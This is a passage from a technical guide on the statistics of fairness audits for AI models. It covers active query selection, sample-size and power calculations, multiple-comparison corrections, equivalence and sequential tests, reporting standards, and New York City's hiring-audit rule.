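The share can also vary between items, in which case it should be proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on each item, up to a maximum of 1. In a test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, this method needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate, to within about 5 points, how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1. The expensive rater in that test was a vote of ten Gemini answers, not a person, and the method took its settings from earlier comparisons of other models. The improvements were smaller when it had to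 learn them from 200 initial labels. A fixed share did nearly as well in most tests because the cheap rater's confidence did not predict its errors well.

If the cheap rater grades the same answer differently each time, the evaluator can also average several grades. Saha, Wagde and Kveton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, grade answers more times when their grades vary more. Averaging reduces random variation, but only human labels can correct a rater's bias against one group.

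### Samples that suit an average but not a gap

An active method that minimizes error in the overall accuracy estimate neglects small groups, as the survey version of Neyman allocation does. If a group has 7% of users, the variance of its accuracy estimate has a weight of $0.07^2$, or about 0.5%, in the variance of the overall estimate, but a weight of 1 in the variance of the gap. Setting a quota for each group prevents this neglect.

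Choosing items separately for each group can also break up the pairs in a crossed design, whose benefit depends on people labeling both versions of a prompt. Losing this overlap can make comparisons less reliable. When Liu, Zou and colleagues tested 19 question-answering systems with 250 labels per system, score-based quotas gave more precise estimates for 13 systems but identified the best system less often, in 97.2% of runs instead of 99.1%. About 80% of the increase in the average variance of the differences between systems came from their errors becoming less correlated.

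The evaluator should therefore select base prompts and have people label both versions of each one. The evaluator should predict whether the two versions will get different scores, because a prompt that is equally hard in both dialects contributes little to the error of the estimated gap.

### BAFA and the search for informative queries

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed an active method that targets the gap directly. Their Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA) is for outside auditors who pay for every query to a model. It measures the gap in AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For a toxicity filter, this is the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one. BAFA works in rounds:

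1. The auditor queries the model on a small starting sample that includes both groups.
2. BAFA trains two small language models, called surrogates, to reproduce all the scores seen so far within a set tolerance. One surrogate makes the gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. The gaps of the two surrogates are the upper and lower bounds, and the midpoint is the estimate. The audit stops if the bounds are close enough.
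4. Otherwise, BAFA finds the unqueried items on which the two surrogates disagree most. It adjusts the ranking to keep the mix of groups and labels close to that of the full pool.
5. The auditor queries the model on the top items and returns to step 2.

Disagreement matters because an answer to such an item rules out at least one of the surrogates, which pulls the bounds together.

Two case studies each used a pool of about 50,000 items. CivilComments contains news-site comments about different groups, and the model had to detect toxic ones. Bias in Bios contains biographies of men and women, and GPT-4.1 mini had to infer their occupations. The table gives the number of queries needed to bring the average error over 20 runs below a tolerance. The method in the middle column uses surrogates but chooses the queries by stratified sampling.

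| Case study | Tolerance | Stratified sampling alone | Surrogates with stratified queries | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| CivilComments | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

The best result is a 41-fold reduction, from 5,956 queries to 144. That factor is uncertain, because the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. Most of the reduction came from the surrogates, which cut the number of queries by a factor of 13. Choosing the queries actively cut it by another factor of three.

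The CivilComments result is also a favorable case. The researchers planted the disparity by training the model on wrong labels for comments about marginalized groups, which created a large gap of about 0.14. The gap in Bias in Bios was natural and only 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who reported no gap without making any queries would have been within a tolerance of 0.05. BAFA was less accurate than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries in that study. On CivilComments, its advantage had mostly disappeared after 1,000 queries.

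BAFA's bounds aren't confidence intervals. They contained the true gap at least 95% of the time on CivilComments but only 33 to 37% of the time on Bias in Bios, where the small surrogates approximated GPT-4.1 mini poorly. When the bounds missed, they missed by about 0.01 on average. An auditor who needs a defensible interval should therefore set aside some queries for an ordinary random sample from each group.

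BAFA also assumes that the auditor already knows the correct label and group for every item in the pool, so it saves queries to the model but no human labels. Retraining the surrogates in every round takes considerable computing power. BAFA suits an auditor with a large labeled dataset and expensive access to a model. Evaluators who spend most of their budget on labels or participants will get more from stratification.

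### Query bounds for many groups

As with detecting the largest of many gaps, the number of queries needed to estimate the rates of $k$ groups directly to within $\epsilon$ is proportional to $k/\epsilon^2$. For ten groups and an error of 2 percentage points, that is about 25,000 queries, ignoring constants. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies when an auditor needs fewer.

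In this method, each query is a combination of one item from every group, and the model's owner reveals only how the decisions differ between groups. The auditor starts with a set of possible patterns of differences and discards those that contradict an answer. The auditor needs to query a combination only if the remaining patterns disagree about its result. The final pattern must be right for all but a share $\epsilon$ of combinations. Each comparison is −1, 0 or 1, so a wrong one is off by at most 2, and every estimated gap is within $2\epsilon$ of its true value, apart from the sampling error of the pool.

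The number of queries depends on two properties of the possible patterns. The dimension $D_k$ measures how varied they are. The star number $S_k$ is the largest number of combinations that an auditor might have to check one by one, because for each of them some pattern differs from a reference pattern only there. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method needs at most

$$\min\left\{S_k,\; \frac{D_k}{\epsilon}\right\}$$

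queries, and no method can always succeed with fewer than

$$\max\left\{D_k,\; \min\left\{S_k,\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right\}\right\}.$$

Halving the tolerance therefore at most roughly doubles the upper bound, while it quadruples the number of samples needed for direct estimation. If $S_k$ is small, a tighter tolerance requires almost no additional samples.

An evaluator of language models can't calculate a sample size from these bounds, because nobody knows $D_k$ or $S_k$ for such a model. The bounds also assume that the true pattern is among the candidates and that the model always gives the same answer to the same item. Ajarra and Basu tested the method on linear models, random forests and small neural networks with tabular data. After 1,000 queries, each using one item from every group, the method generally had a smaller error than direct estimation. They measured the gap in how often the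 model gives a positive decision, and this gap can be zero even when the model is much less accurate for one group.

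## Checking what the design can detect and reporting it

Even a well-divided test can be too small to answer the evaluator's question. Before running it, the evaluator should calculate the smallest gap the test can reliably detect and compare that with the smallest gap that would matter.

### The sample-size formula

Singh and colleagues test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance $U_{\text{tol}}$, the largest gap the auditor is willing to accept. It can be zero. The significance level $\alpha$ is the probability of a false alarm when the true gap is exactly at the tolerance. Power, written $1-\beta$, is the probability of detecting a true gap of size $\tau$. Auditors usually choose 5% and 80%. If a share $\pi$ of the items goes to the first group, the required total is

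$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{(\tau-U_{\text{tol}})^2}\left(\frac{s_1^2}{\pi}+\frac{s_2^2}{1-\pi}\right).$$

With the usual choices, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. A measured gap counts as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors above the tolerance. In 20% of repetitions, the measured gap falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. The true gap must therefore lie $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors above the tolerance for the test to succeed 80% of the time.

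The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level. Singh and colleagues look for a gap in only one direction, so their false-alarm rate is 2.5%. A one-sided test at 5% would use 1.645 and require a 21% smaller sample. The calculations below keep 1.96.

### Rates that use only some of the items

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Like the true positive rate, it uses only some of a group's items, in this case those the model labels positive.

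Let $f$ be the share of a group's items that count toward the measure and $R$ the true rate among them. For each item, let $b$ be 1 if it counts and 0 otherwise, and let $a$ be 1 if it counts and is a success. The estimated rate is the average of $a$ divided by the average of $b$. In a large sample, its error is approximately the average of $(a-Rb)/f$. The quantity $a-Rb$ equals $1-R$ with probability $fR$, $-R$ with probability $f(1-R)$, and zero for items that don't count. Its mean is zero and its variance is $fR(1-R)$. Dividing by $f^2$ gives the variance per item:

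$$s^2 = \frac{R(1-R)}{f}.$$

For the true positive rate, $f$ is the share of actual positives, which gives the same formula as before. For precision, $f$ is the share of positive predictions. Singh and colleagues' table of variances has a misprint in the precision row, which uses the true positive rate where $R$ should be the precision. The row for negative predictive value, the share of negative predictions that are correct, has the same kind of error.

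Suppose a filter flags 20% of posts and catches 80% of the harmful ones, and half of the posts it flags are harmful. The correct variance for precision is $0.25/0.2 = 1.25$, but the misprinted formula gives 0.8, which would make the planned sample 36% too small.

### The census example

Singh and colleagues apply their formula to a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than \$50,000. The model predicts a high income for 44% of white people and 35% of Black people. With the best split, detecting this gap takes 855 people. The requirement depends heavily on the measure:

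| Measure | Gap (points) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive predictions | 9 | 855 |
| True positive rate | 11 | 1,379 |
| Precision | 6 | 4,364 |
| True negative rate | 3 | 6,540 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.3 | 846,671 |

For the first measure, the best split is almost exactly equal, and equal groups would add less than one person to the total. Proportional sampling with a 7% minority would take about 3,200 people, including about 220 Black people instead of 420 and nearly 3,000 white people instead of 435.

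Most of the variation in the table comes from the size of the gaps. If the auditor wanted to detect a 5-point gap on every measure, the true negative rate would need fewer people than the true positive rate. A tolerance of 5 points would leave only 4 points of the 9-point gap in positive predictions to detect, so showing that this gap is too large would take about 4,000 people instead of 855.

Singh and colleagues set $\tau$ to the gap they had measured, which is fine for an illustration. An auditor planning a real test should use the smallest gap that would change a decision. An earlier estimate may be too high by chance, and a test planned around it would then be too small.

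### The smallest gap a budget can detect

With a fixed budget, the evaluator can solve the formula for the smallest detectable gap, which is the tolerance plus 2.80 standard errors. The table shows this gap in percentage points for independent items and a tolerance of zero.

| Total items | Equal split, pass rates near 90% | Equal split, pass rates near 50% | 7% minority share, pass rates near 50% |
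|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 24.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 17.4 |
| 2,000 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 12.3 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

A test that is too small can also mislead when it finds a significant gap. With 70 minority items and 930 majority items, a measured gap must exceed 12 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, the test detects it about 12% of the time, and the measured gap is then at least 2.4 times the true one. In 21% of tests, the measured gap is in the wrong direction. *Access Denied* (2025) found such reversals in simulated audits with reduced samples when the true disparity was low.

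When both versions of a prompt get a pass/fail score, the smallest detectable gap is about $2.80\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the share of pairs whose scores differ. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for details in job, loan and university applications that affect a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning. They calculate that 800 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 4.4 points if 20% of pairs differ. With two independent sets of 800 prompts and approval rates near 50%, the smallest detectable gap would be 7.0 points.

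### Several comparisons

An evaluator who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if no gaps exist. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Keeping the same power then takes 42% more items with four comparisons and 90% more with 20. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 30 to 190 attributes per model. At a corrected level of 0.1%, the smallest gap that 800 pairs can detect rises from 4.4 to 6.5 points.

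The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and reports the first $k$ gaps. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the evaluator reports three gaps, compared with one under Bonferroni. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proves that the procedure works in large samples for the paper's test of gaps against a tolerance, provided the groups don't overlap.

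Bonferroni makes more sense when reporting even one false gap would do serious harm, and Benjamini-Hochberg makes more sense when the evaluator will retest any gaps it flags. Both corrections depend on the total number of comparisons the evaluator made, including unreported ones.

### A worked audit

Suppose a city wants to audit a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefits. It can pay for 2,000 graded answers, and each volunteer will write five questions. The city wants to compare native English speakers with people whose first language is Spanish, Chinese, Russian or Bengali. It decides in advance that a gap of 8 percentage points in the share of correct answers would delay the launch.

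1. **Quantity.** The city will measure the gap between each of the four groups and native speakers, using questions they wrote themselves. The result will include any differences in what the groups ask about. If the city also wanted to know whether a new version narrows a gap, it would need about four times as many answers without pairing.
2. **Split.** Earlier results suggest that the chatbot answers 80% of native speakers' questions correctly and 70% of everyone else's. The rule for comparisons with a reference group then assigns about 600 answers to native speakers and 350 to each other group.
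3. **Shared sources.** Earlier data also suggest an intraclass correlation of 0.1 between one person's questions. With five questions each, the design effect is 1.4, so 350 answers are worth 250 independent ones. Each gap has a standard error of 3.5 points.
4. **Detectable gap.** The Bonferroni correction for four comparisons raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.34. The smallest detectable gap is therefore 11.6 points.
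5. **Decision.** The audit would detect an 8-point gap in any given group only 42% of the time, so the city shouldn't run it in this form.

The table compares the alternatives.

| Plan | Graded answers | Smallest detectable gap (points) | Chance of detecting an 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups separately | 2,000 | 11.6 | 42% |
| Four groups merged | 2,000 | 6.4 | 94% |
| One of the four groups | 2,000 | 6.4 | 94% |
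| Four groups separately, larger budget | 4,230 | 8.0 | 80% |

Merging makes sense if the city suspects the chatbot has trouble with second-language English in general. But if the gap is 12 points for Bengali speakers and zero for the other three groups, the merged gap is only 3 points, and the audit has a 26% chance of detecting it. If the city has reason to worry about one language in particular, it should spend the budget on that group.

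Asking each volunteer for one question instead of five would lower the smallest gap the merged audit could detect to 5.4 points, but the city would have to recruit 2,000 people instead of 400.

Skipping the third step can make a test look far more precise than it is. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a language model's judgments, has 8,387 scores but only 63 test items. Scores for the same item have an intraclass correlation of 0.066, so the full set gives about as much precision as 870 independent scores.

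### What a null result means

Suppose the city runs the merged audit and measures a gap of 3 points. The 95% interval is about −1.5 to 7.5 points, so the gap isn't significant. The data are compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of 7 points. The city learns much more from the interval than from a statement that the audit found no significant difference.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) tested whether writing assistants bring gender bias into student essays, with about 20 essays per gender in each condition. For the neutral assistant, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.875 standard deviations. The measured difference was 0.22 and not significant. The paper attributes this to low power rather than an absence of bias, but the data are consistent with either explanation, since a rough 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations.

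To support a claim that a gap is small, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, which rejects the assumption that the gap is at least a margin $\delta$ in either direction if the evidence against it is strong enough. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains that the test succeeds at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.

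In the city's audit, the 90% interval runs from −0.7 to 6.7 points, which shows that the gap is smaller than 8 points but not that it is smaller than 5. With an equal split and pass rates near 50%, an evaluator needs about 3,400 items for an 80% chance of showing that a gap is below 5 points when the true gap is zero. If the true gap is 2 points, the number rises to about 6,900.

The choice of test determines who benefits from a small sample. With an ordinary test, a model passes unless the data prove a gap, so a developer could pass by testing very little. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that an ordinary test has the opposite problem with very large datasets, flagging even trivial gaps. With an equivalence test, a model passes only if the data show that the gap is within the tolerance. Singh and colleagues consider the ordinary test suitable for outside auditors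 and suggest that internal audits might reverse it in this way. If a developer claims a model is fair, the model should have to pass an equivalence test.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* shows how much data it can take to rule out a bias. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. To check whether these results ruled out biases as large as those an earlier study reported, the researchers set margins of 0.090 points for ratings on a five-point scale and 0.067 positions for rankings of four candidates.

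In hiring, applications with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than those with white names. The 95% interval just excluded zero, but the 90% interval ended at 0.084, inside the margin, so the gap was nominally significant but demonstrably small. The first hiring rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions. After 12,000 more ranked applications, the data ruled out a penalty above 0.052 positions. The researchers disclose that they ordered this extension after seeing the first result. In lending and emergency care, the smallest detectable effects were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of the published size could have been missed.

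They also checked their method by planting artificial disparities in the emergency-care rankings. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not distinguish the two smallest, 0.05 and 0.10, from zero. An evaluator can run the same kind of check on pilot data to find errors in the analysis that a power formula can't reveal.

### Stopping early

An evaluator who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant one will raise too many false alarms. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%.

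One remedy from clinical trials is the O'Brien-Fleming rule, which requires much stronger evidence to stop a test early. In the version Arcuschin and colleagues used, a test with an overall level of 5% could stop halfway only if the p-value was below 0.6%. They also dropped an attribute once its chance of reaching significance fell below 1%. Together, the two rules saved about a third of the queries.

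Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that allows the auditor to check after every result. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that one group will do better than the other. After each pair of results, one from each group, the money is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda_t\,(y_{1t}-y_{2t}),$$

where $y_{1t}$ and $y_{2t}$ are the two scores and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which the method sets from earlier results only. With $\lambda_t=0.2$ and pass/fail scores, the money grows by 20% if only the first group's item passes, shrinks by 20% if only the second group's does, and stays the same otherwise. If there is no gap, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore stop and report a gap as soon as it does.

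The expected number of pairs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\alpha\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap. For pass rates of 45% and 55%, an auditor who somehow knew the best bet would need about 300 pairs on average, or 600 items. A fixed test with 80% power needs about 780. Learning the right bet uses up some of this advantage. But large gaps end the audit quickly, and the auditor doesn't have to guess the size of the gap in advance.

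To test against a tolerance $\epsilon$, the auditor splits the money between two bets, one for each direction, and subtracts $\epsilon$ from the difference in scores. The number of pairs needed then depends on $\Delta-\epsilon$ instead of $\Delta$, so the test needs very many pairs when the gap is close to the tolerance.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found the same using a different sequential test, with a tolerance of 5 points and a limit of 4,000 queries. Audits of a 17-point gap in positive predictions took 191 queries on average. Audits of a 9-point gap took 2,349, and a quarter of them ended without a verdict. For gaps of about 8 points in the true positive rate, 70 to 80% of audits ended without a verdict. Their stopping thresholds don't guarantee exact error rates, whereas the betting test guarantees its limit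 on false alarms.

An audit that stops as soon as the gap looks large will tend to overestimate the gap. An evaluator who mainly wants to know the size of a gap should fix the sample in advance.

### What a report should contain

Readers can judge a reported gap only if they know how the evaluator measured it. They should expect:

- the number of items, prompts and sources or participants in each group, and for measures such as the true positive rate, the number of items that count toward it
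- the gap with a confidence interval that accounts for shared prompts and sources
- the tolerance, the smallest detectable gap and whether the evaluator set the tolerance before seeing the results
- the number of comparisons and the correction for them
- the stopping rule and any data that the evaluator added later
- every group that the evaluator merged or left out, with its size

The interval is still needed when every group meets a minimum size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates only for groups with at least 30 positives and 30 negatives. If two groups have 30 positives each and true positive rates near 80%, the smallest detectable gap is 29 points.

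That study also reran fairness audits with different numerical settings, which can slightly change a model's outputs. Of the 17 pass/fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the 5-point criterion, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. Readers can't tell from a "pass" or "fail" alone whether the interval contained the criterion.

The confidence interval also has to match the design. Arcuschin and colleagues report 52 significant biases, but the 95% intervals for 17 of them include zero, probably because the tests account for the pairing of prompts while the intervals use a formula for independent samples.

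### New York City's audit rule

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. Under the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor must report, for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, the share of its applicants who were selected. The auditor must also report each group's impact ratio, which is its share divided by the share in the most-selected group. The rule doesn't require a minimum group size, a confidence interval or a power calculation.

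The rule's section on data requirements lets employers use test data if their historical data are insufficient for a "statistically significant" audit, but the rule never defines the term. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) criticizes this ambiguity, but overstates the requirement by saying that the audits must produce statistically significant results.

The rule's examples show why group size matters. The lowest impact ratio in the first example of *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, is 0.79. It is for a group of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and an approximate 95% interval around 0.79 runs from 0.44 to 1.40. The New York rule sets no passing ratio, but readers may well compare such ratios with the 0.80 threshold in the federal four-fifths rule. *A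 Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) distinguishes the federal rule from New York's duty to report.

The closest thing to a size requirement is a clause that lets auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that auditors use it to exclude small groups, on the grounds that they have too few people for meaningful statistics. But a percentage is a poor guide to precision. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could exclude a group of 1,900 people, even though its selection rate would have a standard error of only about 1 percentage point. In the rule's second example, which has 168 applicants, the auditor has to include groups of just four people because each makes up 2.4% of the data.

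Auditors who exclude a group must still justify the exclusion and publish the group's size and selection rate. Employers must publish the same figures for all other groups, so readers can calculate the missing confidence intervals.
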